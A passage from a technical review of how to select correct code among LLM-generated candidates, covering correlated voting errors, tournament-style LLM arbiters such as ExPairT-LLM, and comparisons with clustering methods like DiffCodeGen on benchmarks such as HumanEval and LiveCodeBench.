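No number of votes raises accuracy above 0.80. Someone who knew only the single-vote accuracy could not tell the two models apart, and would greatly overestimate the accuracy of 25 votes from the second.

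### Why separate votes can still be wrong together

Voters can make the same mistake without talking to each other. Dietrich and Spiekermann give the example of an innocent defendant who looks exactly like the murderer recorded by a security camera. Jurors who never meet will mostly convict, because they have all seen the same misleading evidence. Similarly, an ambiguous phrase in a specification can lead repeated calls to a model to return the same wrong answer.

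They show that this makes Condorcet's two conditions hard to satisfy together. If p is an average over many questions, it may well exceed 1/2, but the votes are correlated because they all tend to be right on easy questions and wrong on misleading ones. If the question and everything else that influences all the voters are fixed, the votes can plausibly be independent. But then p has to exceed 1/2 on that particular question, which it won't if the question is misleading.

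Their own theorem weakens the second condition. Voters may be worse than chance on some questions, provided that each accuracy above 0.5 is at least as common as the accuracy equally far below 0.5. For example, an accuracy of 0.7 must be at least as common as one of 0.3. Adding voters then still makes the majority more reliable, but its accuracy approaches a limit below 1 unless the voters are better than chance on every question.

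Without even that condition, voting can lower accuracy. Consider a model that is right 90 percent of the time on half of its questions and 40 percent of the time on the other half. Its accuracy is 0.65 with one vote, 0.66 with three, 0.65 with five and 0.58 with 25, and it approaches 0.50 as the number of votes grows. *Are More LLM Calls All You Need?* (2024) attributes this kind of rise and fall to a mix of easy and difficult questions, because extra calls help on the easy ones and hurt on the difficult ones. Bay and Yearick (2026) point out in *When More Sampling Hurts* that accuracy under repeated votes from one model approaches the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is right.

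Letting voters abstain does not raise that limit. *Increasing LLM response trustworthiness using voting ensembles* (2025) analyses a model in which each vote can go to the right answer, a wrong answer or neither. With enough votes, the best possible accuracy depends only on how many questions are deceptive enough to draw more votes to a wrong answer than to the right one.

Bay and Yearick also borrow a formula from survey sampling for the number of independent votes that n correlated votes are worth:

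n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Here ρ is the correlation between two votes on the same question, measured over many questions. For the model that misreads one question in five, ρ is 0.58. Five of its votes estimate its accuracy as precisely as 1.5 independent votes would, and no number of its votes is worth more than 1.7 independent ones. These figures don't give the accuracy of the majority vote, which depends on which answer is most common.

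Using a panel of different models reduces the correlation but need not remove it. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) treats each model's result on a question as the sum of a part common to the whole panel and a part of its own. As the panel grows, the separate parts cancel and the common part remains. The majority's error then approaches

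1 − Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and ρ is now the correlation between those underlying sums. For models that are right 80 percent of the time, an unlimited majority would still be wrong on about 4 percent of questions at ρ = 0.24 and on 18 percent at ρ = 0.85. Most of the correlations measured in that study, between openly available models from different families, lay between those two values.

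### Votes with more than two answers

Programs often split into more than two output clusters. The right answer then doesn't need a majority to win a vote, only to be more common than any single wrong answer. But Chen, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Scaling Laws for the Test-Time Compute of Large Language Models*, note that if a model gives the right answer 45 percent of the time and one particular wrong answer 46 percent, the chance that a vote picks the right answer approaches zero as the number of votes increases.

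The result of many votes depends on both the accuracy of each vote and whether the wrong votes agree with each other. *Which Answers Agree?* (Gui, Chen and Shen, 2026) considers drawing nine responses at random from 20 stored ones, eight of them correct, and taking the most frequent answer. This answer is right 20.5 percent of the time if all twelve wrong responses give the same answer, and 97.8 percent of the time if they give twelve different answers. Every other division of the wrong responses gives a result between these two.

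The largest-cluster rule therefore works well for candidate programs when their bugs differ and badly when they share the same bug. Adding tests written by a model doesn't necessarily help. *B4* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a model has written four programs and five tests for adding two numbers, and two of the tests are wrong. The two correct programs pass the three correct tests. One faulty program passes four tests, including both wrong ones, so choosing the program that passes the most tests would select it. CodeT, an established method, scores each cluster by multiplying its number of programs by the number of tests they pass. The correct pair gets 2 × 3 = 6 points and the faulty program gets 1 × 4 = 4. But a second copy of the faulty program would raise its cluster's score to 8, and CodeT would choose it.

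Their own method looks for the most probable combination of correct programs and correct tests. To calculate that probability, they assume that a faulty program's chance of passing a test depends only on whether the test is correct. This assumption leaves out the case in which one misreading of the task produced both the program and the test.

### What ExPairT-LLM guarantees

An arbiter can pick an output that few programs return, so a program from a small cluster can win a tournament. Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen prove their guarantee for a perfect arbiter by following the correct program from round to round.

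In each round, the cluster containing the correct program wins all its comparisons. Every other cluster loses at least one, so the correct cluster has the highest score and survives. If that cluster also contains a faulty program, the algorithm compares the first program in the cluster with each of the others. The first program cannot be equivalent to both the correct program and the faulty one, because those two behave differently. A perfect arbiter therefore finds a difference, and the algorithm plays another round. It stops only when all the remaining programs are correct.

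For an arbiter that makes mistakes, they prove a lower bound on the chance that the correct cluster wins a given round. They assume that the arbiter's answers are independent. They also assume that it picks the correct cluster over a wrong one with probability p, always greater than 0.5, and that between two wrong clusters it is equally likely to pick either. Let there be n wrong clusters. For any whole number j from 1 to n − 1,

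P(correct cluster wins) ≥ P(X ≥ j + 2) · [ 1 − n · P(Y ≥ j + 1) ].

X is the number of wrong clusters that the correct cluster beats, out of n. Y is the number of other wrong clusters that a particular wrong cluster beats, out of n − 1. If no wrong cluster beats more than j of the others, none can score more than j + 1, because the only other point it can win is against the correct cluster. A score of j + 2 is then enough for the correct cluster to win. The expression in square brackets is a lower bound on the probability that no wrong cluster beats more than j of the others. Any j can be used, so we choose the one that gives the highest bound.

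With 25 wrong clusters and p = 0.9, the best choice is j = 18, which gives a bound of 0.97 × 0.92 = 0.89. With fewer clusters the bound is much weaker. With two clusters no value of j is permitted, but none is needed, because the tournament is a single query to the arbiter and succeeds with probability p.

The table gives the exact chance for small tournaments, calculated from the same assumptions with p = 0.9 and ties broken at random. For comparison, the last column gives the chance in a simple knockout, where the losing cluster drops out after each query.

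| Clusters | Queries in the tournament | Proved lower bound | Actual chance of success | Chance in a knockout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | none | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 6 | 0.18 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 6 | 15 | 0.41 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| 26 | 325 | 0.89 | at least 0.89 | 0.61 |

With three or four clusters, a full tournament, which compares every pair, takes more queries than a knockout and is no more accurate. It becomes more accurate than a knockout when there are more clusters, but with six the gain is still modest. ExPairT-LLM averages 16.1 membership queries per HumanEval task, which is roughly the number for one full tournament among six clusters.

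They prove another formula for the chance of noticing that a surviving cluster contains programs that behave differently. Take a cluster of m programs, d of them faulty. Let r be the chance that the arbiter finds a distinguishing input for a correct and a faulty program, and s the chance that it finds one for two faulty programs. Then

P(difference found) = (m − d)/m · [1 − (1 − r)ᵈ] + d/m · [1 − (1 − r)ᵐ⁻ᵈ (1 − s)ᵈ⁻¹].

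The first term covers the case where the program the algorithm compares with the others is correct, and the second covers the case where it is faulty.

With five programs, one faulty, and r = 0.6, the chance is 0.67. Most of the failures are harmless, because if the first program is correct and the arbiter misses the faulty one, the algorithm still returns a correct program. It returns the faulty program only if that program comes first and the arbiter fails to distinguish it from any of the other four, which has a probability of about 0.005. Here too, the smallest groups have the least protection. With one correct and one faulty program, the probability of returning the faulty one is 0.2.

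### Whether the arbiter's answers are independent

Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen defend the independence assumption by pointing out that each query is a separate call, with no memory of the others. This is a good reason to think that one answer doesn't influence the next, but it doesn't rule out a common cause. Every call in a tournament goes to the same model with the same specification, and each comparison that involves the correct cluster shows the same correct outputs. An arbiter that takes "median" to mean the lower middle value will pick 2 over 3 in every call.

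To support the assumption that p is above 0.5, they measured how often an arbiter answered such queries correctly over a whole benchmark, and found 0.87 for one set of programs and 0.96 for another. Those are averages over many tasks, which raises the difficulty that Dietrich and Spiekermann describe. The theorem applies only when answers are independent and better than chance on the task at hand, and an arbiter with a high average can still be consistently wrong on some tasks.

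An arbiter that is always right on 90 percent of tasks and always rejects the correct output on the other 10 percent has an average accuracy of 0.9. With 101 clusters, the bound for p = 0.9 is above 0.99, but this arbiter succeeds on only 90 percent of tasks, however many clusters there are. In a small tournament, it does better than the theory predicts. With four clusters, it succeeds on 90 percent of tasks, compared with 81 percent for an arbiter whose errors are independent, because its errors all fall on the same 10 percent of tasks.

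The assumption about two wrong clusters matters even more. Some wrong outputs are more plausible than others, and an arbiter may well prefer 2, a recognised kind of median, to any output that comes from a bug. Suppose there are 26 clusters and one wrong cluster beats the other 24 wrong ones, which gives it 24 points. The correct cluster then has to beat it and lose to at most one other cluster, and with one loss it only ties. With p = 0.9 and everything else unchanged, the correct cluster's chance of winning falls from at least 0.89 to about 0.17.

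### Repeating each comparison

Chen and colleagues state their guarantees for one particular problem instead of an average over many. They use a knockout in which the arbiter compares each pair K times and the majority winner goes through. Let g be the probability that the model writes a correct solution, and let c, which must be above 0.5, be the lowest probability with which the arbiter picks the correct solution from any pair of one correct and one incorrect solution. With N candidates,

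P(failure) ≤ (1 − g)ᴺ + ⌈log₂ N⌉ · e^(−2K(c − 0.5)²).

The first term is the chance that the model never writes a correct solution. The second is an upper bound on the chance that a correct one is knocked out in one of the ⌈log₂ N⌉ rounds. For example, if g = 0.3 and c = 0.7, then 16 candidates and 100 comparisons per pair (1,500 comparisons in total) bring the chance of failure below 0.5%.

This is the best theoretical argument for using an arbiter instead of counting programs. In the earlier example, six of the ten programs return 3 and three return 2. If the specification asks for the lower middle value, 2 is correct, but the largest-cluster rule chooses 3, and generating more programs only makes that choice more certain. The knockout will choose 2 if the arbiter prefers correct programs to incorrect ones more than half the time in every pairing. But the arbiter is often the same model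 that wrote programs returning 3 twice as often as programs returning 2, and whatever led it to misread the task then may lead it to do so again. If it prefers 3 to 2 even slightly more than half the time, repeating the comparison makes the wrong choice nearly certain.

Chen and colleagues also analyse a league, in which each candidate meets randomly chosen opponents and the one with the highest average win rate is selected. A league can tolerate a consistent error on one kind of pair. Suppose the averaging definition applies and, of ten programs, six return 2.5, three return 3 and one returns 2. The arbiter always picks 3 over 2.5 and 2.5 over 2, but wrongly picks 2 over 3. In ExPairT-LLM's tournament, each cluster gets one point, so they tie. In the league, a program that returns 3 does well because most of its opponents return 2.5. If a meeting between equal outputs counts as half a win,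 the expected win rates are 0.75 for 3, 0.40 for 2.5 and 0.35 for 2.

The proof for the league requires some correct solution to have a higher average win rate than every incorrect one. In this example the margin is 0.35, so the proof's bound on the chance of failure drops below 1 only with more than 400 candidates, although the method may work with far fewer. If the arbiter also prefers 2 to 2.5, the win rate of 2 is 0.95, so the requirement is not met and the league picks 2.

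## Experiments on choosing the correct output

Every guarantee for a tournament assumes that the arbiter prefers correct outputs to wrong ones, and only an experiment can show whether a particular model does. The usual experiment uses tasks with hidden tests. A model writes the candidate programs, an arbiter or a simpler rule picks one, and the researchers run the hidden tests on that program. An arbiter is worth running only if it beats the largest-cluster rule on the same candidates, not just a random choice, but many experiments leave out the comparison with the largest-cluster rule.

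In an early experiment of this kind, Fan and colleagues (2024) found that LLMCodeChoice improved pass@1 by 3.6 to 7 percent over CodeT on HumanEval and MBPP, a set of short Python tasks that mostly have one-sentence descriptions. CodeT scores programs partly by tests whose expected outputs a model predicted, whereas LLMCodeChoice has a model choose among the outputs the programs returned. The gain fits their claim that choosing an output is easier than predicting one, but it doesn't isolate that effect, because LLMCodeChoice also searches for inputs on which the programs' outputs differ and CodeT does not.

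### How well models predict outputs

LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems sorted by date, includes a test in which the model gets a problem description and an input and has to write the correct output. *DuET* (Han, Kim et al., 2026) compares several ways of predicting the output on 442 problems. The results below are for GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from April 2024.

| Method | Correct outputs (%) |
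|---|---|
| Predict the output once | 65.8 |
| Take the most frequent of ten predictions | 74.2 |
| Write a program and run it on the input | 69.4 |
| Write ten programs and take the most frequent output | 75.5 |
| DuET | 81.1 |

DuET combines votes from two sources. The model writes ten programs, which a computer runs, and ten plans in pseudocode (an informal outline of a program's steps), which the model works through itself. The two methods fail for different reasons. On 76 of the newer problems, Han and colleagues split the cases by whether the model's program was correct. When it was correct, running it always gave the right output, but working through the pseudocode did so only 86.7 percent of the time, which they attribute to mistakes in carrying out the steps. When the program was wrong, running it gave the right output 39.4 percent of the time.

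An arbiter that chooses among real outputs avoids mistakes in carrying out a program's steps, because a computer has already run them. It can still choose badly if it has misunderstood the task.

Better predictions do not always lead to better selection. In a second experiment, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model Meta released in 2024, wrote 20 candidate programs for each of 554 easy LiveCodeBench problems. It also predicted the expected outputs for five inputs per problem, and the researchers ranked the candidates using these predictions.

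| Source of the expected outputs | Pass@1 (%) |
|---|---|
| None (no selection) | 33.9 |
| Direct prediction, as in CodeT | 54.2 |
| Running programs the model wrote | 48.6 |
| Working through pseudocode | 55.9 |
| Both, as in DuET | 57.4 |

On the 76 newer problems, this model predicted outputs more accurately by running programs (46.3 percent correct) than by predicting them directly (34.0 percent), but running programs was 5.6 points worse for ranking candidates. Han and colleagues suggest that this happened because the expected outputs came from the same kind of program they were supposed to check. If most of the programs mishandle an empty list, the expected output for an empty list will be wrong too, and the faulty candidates will pass. Because of such shared errors, a prediction method's average accuracy is a poor guide to its value for selection, which also depends on its mistakes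 being different from the candidates' mistakes.

The table also shows that predicted outputs can be very useful, since direct prediction raised pass@1 by 20 points over no selection. The problems were easy and the model was weak, so there was a lot of room for improvement. Every model in these two experiments dates from 2024 or earlier, and current models probably predict outputs much better.

### Showing the judge code or outputs

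If many of a judge's errors come from mistakes in tracing programs, it should do better when it sees what the programs returned. Li and colleagues tested this in their work on S∗. They generated eight candidate programs per problem, let each model debug its programs on the public examples, and compared four ways of choosing among them. The percentages are pass@1 on LiveCodeBench problems from August to November 2024.

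| Model that wrote the programs | Public examples only | Judge compares code | Tests with predicted outputs | Judge sees execution results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 42.3 | 42.3 | 42.3 | 44.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 54.6 | 55.5 | 57.8 | 58.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 54.1 | 56.3 | 55.2 | 57.3 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 64.3 | 68.6 | 65.9 | 69.7 |
| Mean of the rows | 53.8 | 55.7 | 55.3 | 57.5 |

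Tests with predicted outputs helped with three of the four models and did almost as well as a judge that compared code. This report uses a mean of 55.3 for these tests instead of the published 53.1, which does not match the rows it averages.

The judge scored 1.0 to 2.8 points higher with execution results than with code alone. The gain appears in all four rows, so chance is a less likely explanation, but it is small and the researchers ran each experiment only once. Some of the gain may also come from the choice of inputs, because the judge in the last column saw results on inputs chosen to make the two programs' outputs differ.

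None of the four columns shows results for the largest-cluster rule. Li and colleagues report that rule elsewhere, on 511 LiveCodeBench problems, where S∗ scored 3.7 points higher with o1-mini and up to 17.5 points higher with weaker models. But S∗ debugged its candidate programs before choosing among them, while the largest-cluster rule chose among the model's original programs, so these differences combine the effects of debugging and selection.

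On CodeContests, a set of 165 difficult contest problems, S∗ returned a correct program for 48.5 percent of the problems when o1-mini wrote the candidates. Perfect selection would have reached 58.2 percent. S∗ succeeded on 80 of the 96 problems with a correct candidate. The other 69 had none, so no judge could have helped. Across the five models tested, S∗ succeeded on 73 to 90 percent of the problems with a correct candidate.

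*Inferring Code Correctness from Specification* (Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) presents TRAILS, a tool that judges one program at a time without showing the model any code. TRAILS runs the program on up to nine inputs, shows the model the specification with each input and output, and asks whether the output is correct. The program passes if the model accepts a large enough share of the outputs. For comparison, Tambon and Papadakis gave the same models the specification and the code and asked for one verdict after step-by-step reasoning.

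One example shows how the code can mislead a judge. The task is to name the winner of a coin game in which Alice moves first. For one input, Alice should win, but the program returned "Bob". The judge that read the code followed the program's logic and accepted that answer. The judge that saw only the specification, the input and the output detected the contradiction.

They measured accuracy with the *Matthews correlation coefficient*, which takes both kinds of error into account. If a judge accepts *a* correct programs and rejects *b* wrong ones, with *c* false acceptances and *d* false rejections, the coefficient is

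(ab − cd) / √((a + c)(a + d)(b + c)(b + d)).

The coefficient is 1 for a perfect judge and about 0 for one that guesses. In tests with three open models from 2025 (Qwen3-Coder 30B, Devstral Small 24B and Olmo 3.1 32B), TRAILS improved it by up to 39 percent over the judge that read code. For example, if a judge sees 100 correct and 100 wrong programs and falsely rejects 20 of the correct ones, cutting its false acceptances from 40 to about 23 would raise the coefficient by about 39 percent.

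TRAILS hides the code, shows real outputs and combines several verdicts, so it is unclear which of these changes produced the improvement. Tambon and Papadakis also chose the passing threshold after seeing which one worked best, which may make the gain look somewhat larger than it would be on new tasks. Still, the result agrees in direction with the S∗ comparison, and it comes from newer models.

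### The results for ExPairT-LLM

Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen report much larger gains. As the arbiter, o1-mini correctly answered 87 percent of membership queries for HumanEval programs generated by CodeLlama and 96 percent for those generated by DeepSeek-Coder.

o1-mini had more trouble finding hidden differences between programs. When one program was correct and the other was not, it found an input that made their outputs differ for 72 percent of the CodeLlama pairs and 61 percent of the DeepSeek-Coder pairs. The rate may have been lower for DeepSeek-Coder because it was the stronger coding model and made subtler mistakes.

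The main experiment compared ExPairT-LLM with CodeT and B4, a strong baseline. *B4* reports a relative improvement of up to 50 percent over the best simpler rule in the most difficult settings tested. Five code models released between 2022 and early 2024 wrote the candidate programs for HumanEval and MBPP. One of them, Codex, also wrote the candidates for APPS, a larger set that includes contest problems. The table shows the published pass@1 percentages, averaged over the models that wrote the programs.

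| Task set | One program, no selection | CodeT | B4 | ExPairT-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 44.9 | 67.6 | 72.5 | 91.6 |
| MBPP | 50.0 | 75.4 | 77.6 | 81.8 |
| APPS (Codex only) | 25.8 | 50.2 | 54.3 | 81.4 |

Over all eleven combinations of model and task set, ExPairT-LLM beat B4 by 13.0 points and CodeT by 16.6. The biggest lead over B4 was 30.1 points, on HumanEval programs written by CodeGen, although the paper's abstract gives the maximum as 27.1.

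The lead over B4 was only about 4 points on MBPP, and there was no lead on the MBPP programs that Codex wrote. The short task descriptions are a likely reason. One MBPP task is to sum all amicable numbers "from 1 to a specified number". The description doesn't specify whether that number is included, so an arbiter can't determine which reading the hidden tests use.

To measure what the arbiter's choices contributed, the researchers replaced them with the largest-cluster rule. Average pass@1 on HumanEval fell by 24.6 points, to about 67, which is below B4's score. This is the strongest published evidence in this report for using an arbiter instead of counting programs, because the candidates and starting inputs stayed the same. When the researchers kept the arbiter's choices but dropped the search for hidden differences, the average was 7.7 points lower than with the full method.

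However, this evidence comes from an unusually favourable case. On HumanEval, the five models' single programs were right on 38 to 65 percent of the tasks that counted, but ExPairT-LLM reached 89 to 94 percent with all five. Once a correct candidate was available, the result depended much more on o1-mini than on the model that wrote the programs.

B4 and CodeT had no comparable help and used tests that language models had written in advance. Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic-Static Synergistic Selection Method for Candidate Code Solutions with Generated Test Cases*, found that only 33 to 49 percent of the HumanEval tests written by the same five code models were correct. Part of the 13-point lead therefore probably comes from using a stronger model, regardless of the method. The experiment lacks an obvious comparison with programs written by o1-mini itself.

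### What happens when the model judges its own programs

In a second experiment, each model wrote ten candidates per task, wrote the starting inputs and served as the arbiter, so the judge was no stronger than the model that wrote the candidates. The models were o1-mini (2024), DeepSeek-R1 (2025) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025).

| Model | Task set | First program (%) | ExPairT-LLM (%) | Gain (points) |
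|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | APPS | 54.7 | 91.2 | 36.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | APPS | 56.3 | 64.3 | 8.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | APPS | 54.1 | 70.3 | 16.2 |
| o1-mini | LiveCodeBench | 66.7 | 95.8 | 29.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | LiveCodeBench | 55.7 | 88.4 | 32.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | LiveCodeBench | 71.4 | 92.9 | 21.5 |

The three models started with nearly the same scores on APPS but ended with very different ones. DeepSeek-R1 had the largest gain of the three on LiveCodeBench, so its weak result on APPS does not show that it is a poor judge of its own work. The APPS sample contained at most 150 tasks, so an 8-point gain is 12 tasks or fewer. The results do not explain the difference.

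They also leave out the largest-cluster rule. All the gains are measured against the first program the model wrote, and a simple vote would have achieved some of them. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, o1-mini's first program was correct on 76.5 percent of 511 LiveCodeBench problems. The largest-cluster rule raised this to 81.6 percent and S∗ raised it to 85.3 percent, so more than half of the improvement could be achieved without an arbiter.

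### How leaving out tasks changes the percentages

Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen left out tasks on which all or none of the candidates were correct, as earlier work had done. This makes sense for comparing selection methods, because every method gets the same result on those tasks.

When an experiment includes only tasks with both correct and incorrect candidates, its percentages don't measure how often a developer would get a correct program. For example, 100 tasks might include 30 where every candidate is correct, 20 where none is, and 50 with a mixture. If a random choice succeeds on half of the mixed tasks and an arbiter on 90 percent of them, the arbiter raises pass@1 by 40 points on the mixed tasks, from 50 to 90 percent. On all 100 tasks, it raises pass@1 by 20 points, from 55 to 75 percent.

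The researchers seem to have applied the same rule when models judged their own programs. They drew 150 tasks from APPS, but 91.2 percent of 150 is not a whole number, which suggests that some tasks were left out. The o1-mini baseline on LiveCodeBench was also lower here, at 66.7 percent, than the 76.5 percent in Li and colleagues' run on all 511 problems, as one would expect if the rule had removed more easy tasks than impossible ones. The 95.8 percent that ExPairT-LLM reached with o1-mini therefore can't be compared directly with S∗'s 85.3 percent.

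Leaving out tasks makes the advantage over the largest-cluster rule look larger than it would across a whole benchmark, but it does not explain why there is an advantage, since both methods were tested on the same tasks.

### Choosing without a judge

He and colleagues argue that the judge is unnecessary. Their system, DiffCodeGen, published in May 2026, samples 18 programs and then makes its choice without asking a language model to judge anything:

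1. It picks one program and fuzzes it for a minute, keeping inputs that reach new parts of the code.
2. It runs all 18 programs on those inputs.
3. For each pair of programs, it calculates the share of inputs on which their outputs differ.
4. It sorts the programs into two clusters, keeping programs with similar behaviour together.
5. From the larger cluster, it returns the program with the smallest total difference from the others.

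DiffCodeGen measures how much programs differ, so it can use partial agreement. In the median example, no two of the programs A, B and C agree on all four lists, so each forms its own cluster and the largest-cluster rule cannot choose among them. But A differs from B and from C on half of the lists, while B and C differ from each other on three quarters. A is therefore the most central, and it is also correct if the specification requires the average.

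With 18 programs from GPT-4o mini, pass@1 on LiveCodeBench rose from 40.9 to 54.4 percent. For GPT-4.1 mini it rose from 64.6 to 73.2, and for GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI reasoning model from 2025, from 88.5 to 91.2. On a later release of the benchmark, it rose by 1.5 to 5.7 points for the three newer models. The researchers repeated those runs three times, and every result varied by less than one point.

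With GPT-4o mini, DiffCodeGen took 22 minutes to run the whole benchmark, while SkyCoder, a version of S∗ that does without public tests, took 9.9 hours. With Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, DiffCodeGen used 1.1 million input tokens and SkyCoder used 27.2 million. DiffCodeGen still needs a model to write a short program that feeds inputs to a function under test, but that added only about 0.3 million tokens.

DiffCodeGen was also the most accurate method on six of the seven models in a comparison with SkyCoder and a voting method, but earlier results for the largest-cluster rule weaken this evidence. For Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, He and colleagues report 54.0 percent for DiffCodeGen and 45.5 percent for voting, while Li and colleagues had reported 55.9 percent for the largest-cluster rule with the same model and benchmark. Li and colleagues' figures for the 7B and 14B versions are also higher than DiffCodeGen's.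 One difference between the studies is that Li and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write the inputs, whereas He and colleagues had each model write its own.

We also can't learn much about arbiters from SkyCoder's defeat. According to He and colleagues, SkyCoder gives two programs a point each time their outputs match. If that description is accurate, it was another, expensive way of counting agreement.

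Another experiment in the same paper tests arbiters directly by keeping the candidates and fuzzing results and replacing only the final clustering step. In one version, GPT-4.1 mini rated each program from 1 to 10. In another, it compared programs in pairs. A third used a *reward model*, a model trained to score answers by quality. The first column gives the accuracy of a single program.

| Programs written by | One program | DiffCodeGen's clustering | Judge rates each | Judge compares pairs | Reward model |
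|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 44.6 | 46.4 | 50.9 | 49.1 | 45.6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 59.8 | 65.4 | 65.4 | 66.2 | 63.7 |
| GPT-5 nano | 82.5 | 86.6 | 86.5 | 85.3 | 85.4 |

GPT-4.1 mini was better at programming than GPT-4.1 nano, and when it judged nano's programs, it beat clustering by 4.4 points with ratings and 2.7 points with pairwise comparisons. When it judged its own programs, it gained nothing over clustering with ratings and less than a point with comparisons. GPT-5 nano was much better at programming than GPT-4.1 mini, which judged GPT-5 nano's programs no better than clustering did, and slightly worse when it used comparisons. He et al. conclude that a second model is not needed, which is a fair reading of the results for GPT-4.1 mini's own programs and GPT-5 nano's, but not for GPT-4.1 nano's.

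The DiffCodeGen paper acknowledges that clustering fails when most candidates share a misconception or the specification is ambiguous, but maintains that most candidates are right on the vast majority of tasks. Its figures do not support that for weaker models. With GPT-4.1 nano, DiffCodeGen returned a correct program on 278 of 511 tasks (54.4 percent). The larger cluster contained at least 60 percent of the candidates on 489 tasks, so on at least 211 tasks DiffCodeGen returned a wrong program from a cluster with a clear majority. DiffCodeGen always forces the candidates into two clusters, which overstates how closely they agree, but 211 failures are still far too many to treat as rare exceptions.

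Work by Liu, Xue and colleagues also supports selection by agreement. Their method, DS3, takes the inputs from model-written tests and ignores the predicted outputs. It scores each program by how often its results match those of the others, giving more weight to matches with programs that a style checker rates highly. With 200 candidates per task from GPT-3.5 Turbo, DS3 raised pass@1 on HumanEval from 68.4 to 81.7 percent, compared with 78.1 for CodeT. Agreement accounted for most of the gain, since the score was still 79.9 without the style ratings. CodeT also used the predicted outputs and did slightly worse, so on these tasks the predictions appear to have added little beyond comparing the programs' results.

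### Whether the results conflict

One study found that using an arbiter beat choosing the largest cluster by 24.6 points, while another found almost no benefit for two of three models. These results would be compatible if an arbiter helps mainly when it understands the task better than the model that wrote the programs. In the first study, a reasoning model judged programs written by much weaker models. In the second, the benefit disappeared as the model writing the programs became as capable as the arbiter.

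DS3 and ExPairT-LLM fit the same pattern on HumanEval. For programs by DeepSeek-Coder, the best of the five older models at programming, DS3 reached 88.7 percent without a judge and ExPairT-LLM reached 91.6 percent with one. For the other four, ExPairT-LLM was ahead by 14 to 35 points. Small differences mean little because the two teams used slightly different rules for leaving out tasks, but gaps of 14 to 35 points are large. Chen and colleagues reached the related conclusion in *B4* that some selection rules need enough correct tests, while others need correct programs to be common enough among the candidates.

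The S∗ experiment may be only weak evidence against this explanation. GPT-4o mini judged programs by QwQ-32B-Preview, a better programmer, and pass@1 still rose from 64.3 to 69.7 percent. But the baseline was a random choice among programs that had passed the public examples, so clustering might have produced much of the gain. The result would then be consistent with the GPT-5 nano row above. Clustering might also have produced much of the gain when models judged their own programs.

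The form of the question may also matter. ExPairT-LLM's judge was given only a few outputs, and a model had written the starting inputs to suit the task. The judges in He and colleagues' experiment had to assess whole programs using inputs from a fuzzer, many of which may have been uninformative or invalid. The S∗ and TRAILS results suggest that judges do better with concrete outputs than with code alone. A judge as strong as the model that wrote the programs might therefore help more than He and colleagues found if it were asked better questions. Testing this would require using the same candidates and judge and changing only what the judge is shown.

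A developer with access to a stronger model could have it write the program instead of judging the candidates. Using it as an arbiter makes sense if judging is cheaper than writing, or if the programs already exist. Otherwise, the candidates will usually come from the best model available, so there will be no stronger model to judge them.

Models from 2026 have left little to gain on short tasks. With Gemini 3.1 Pro and good inputs, Jiang and colleagues' version of the largest-cluster rule already picked a correct program on 99.3 percent of HumanEval+ tasks, so even a perfect arbiter could have added only about one task. Any remaining benefit must come from harder problems, where candidates still disagree or agree on something wrong. Consulting an arbiter only when no cluster has a clear majority would reduce the number of calls but could miss many errors. In DiffCodeGen's run with GPT-4.1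 nano, if 60 percent counted as a clear majority, this rule would have sent only 22 of the 511 tasks to the arbiter and missed at least 211 on which the majority had chosen a wrong program.

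## Experiments with reasoning traces and repeated votes

A developer with no stronger model to act as judge can still have the same model use more computation on each verdict. Reasoning traces and self-consistency are two ways to do this. Neither gives the model new information about the task.

### Two uses of a reasoning trace

For the earlier input [5, 1, 4, 2], a model can derive the expected output from a specification that defines the median of an even-length list as the average of its two middle numbers. It sorts the list to get 1, 2, 4, 5, averages 2 and 4, and answers 3. Or it can simulate program C line by line. C doesn't sort, so the trace should end at 2.5, the average of the second and third items, 1 and 4. This shows what C returns, but a judge still has to read the specification to know that 2.5 is wrong.

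A model that derives an output can get it wrong by misreading the specification. If it takes "median" to mean the lower middle value, it can sort the list correctly and still answer 2. When simulating a program, a model can lose track of the code or write down what it expects the code to do. Most median functions sort first, so a model tracing program C may sort the list and report 3, which makes C look correct.

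*Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces* (Abdollahi, Tasnia and colleagues, 2025) tested how well four reasoning models (DeepSeek-R1, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4) predict the results of running code. The test used 427 Python programs with 12 inputs each, including boundary cases and invalid inputs. The models predicted the result correctly 85 to 98 percent of the time. The researchers sorted the errors into nine categories, including faulty arithmetic, wrong list positions, skipped statements and mistakes about what built-in functions do. Giving the models a tool to help with arithmetic corrected 58 percent of the arithmetic errors.

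Accuracy would probably be lower on faulty programs. All 427 programs were the benchmarks' own reference solutions, so a model that guessed the purpose of a function such as parse_nested_parens could often get the right output without following the code. The same guess gives the wrong output on program C.

Deriving outputs seems harder. *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* compared expected outputs written by two small models with the outputs of accepted contest programs. On 114 tasks, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B matched the accepted programs 28 percent of the time and Qwen3.5 9B 50 percent, counting only inputs on which the accepted programs agreed. The researchers had switched off Qwen3.5's reasoning mode, so these figures are weak evidence about current reasoning models. But Prasad, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Generate Unit Tests for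 Automated Debugging*, cite earlier work that found the same pattern, in which models could often trace existing code but had more trouble predicting outputs from a specification alone.

### Judging a program by simulated execution

Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *MCTS-Judge*, use both kinds of trace to accept or reject a single program:

1. GPT-4o reads the task and writes test inputs with expected outputs. It checks each pair several times, and the system keeps only the pairs that pass every check.
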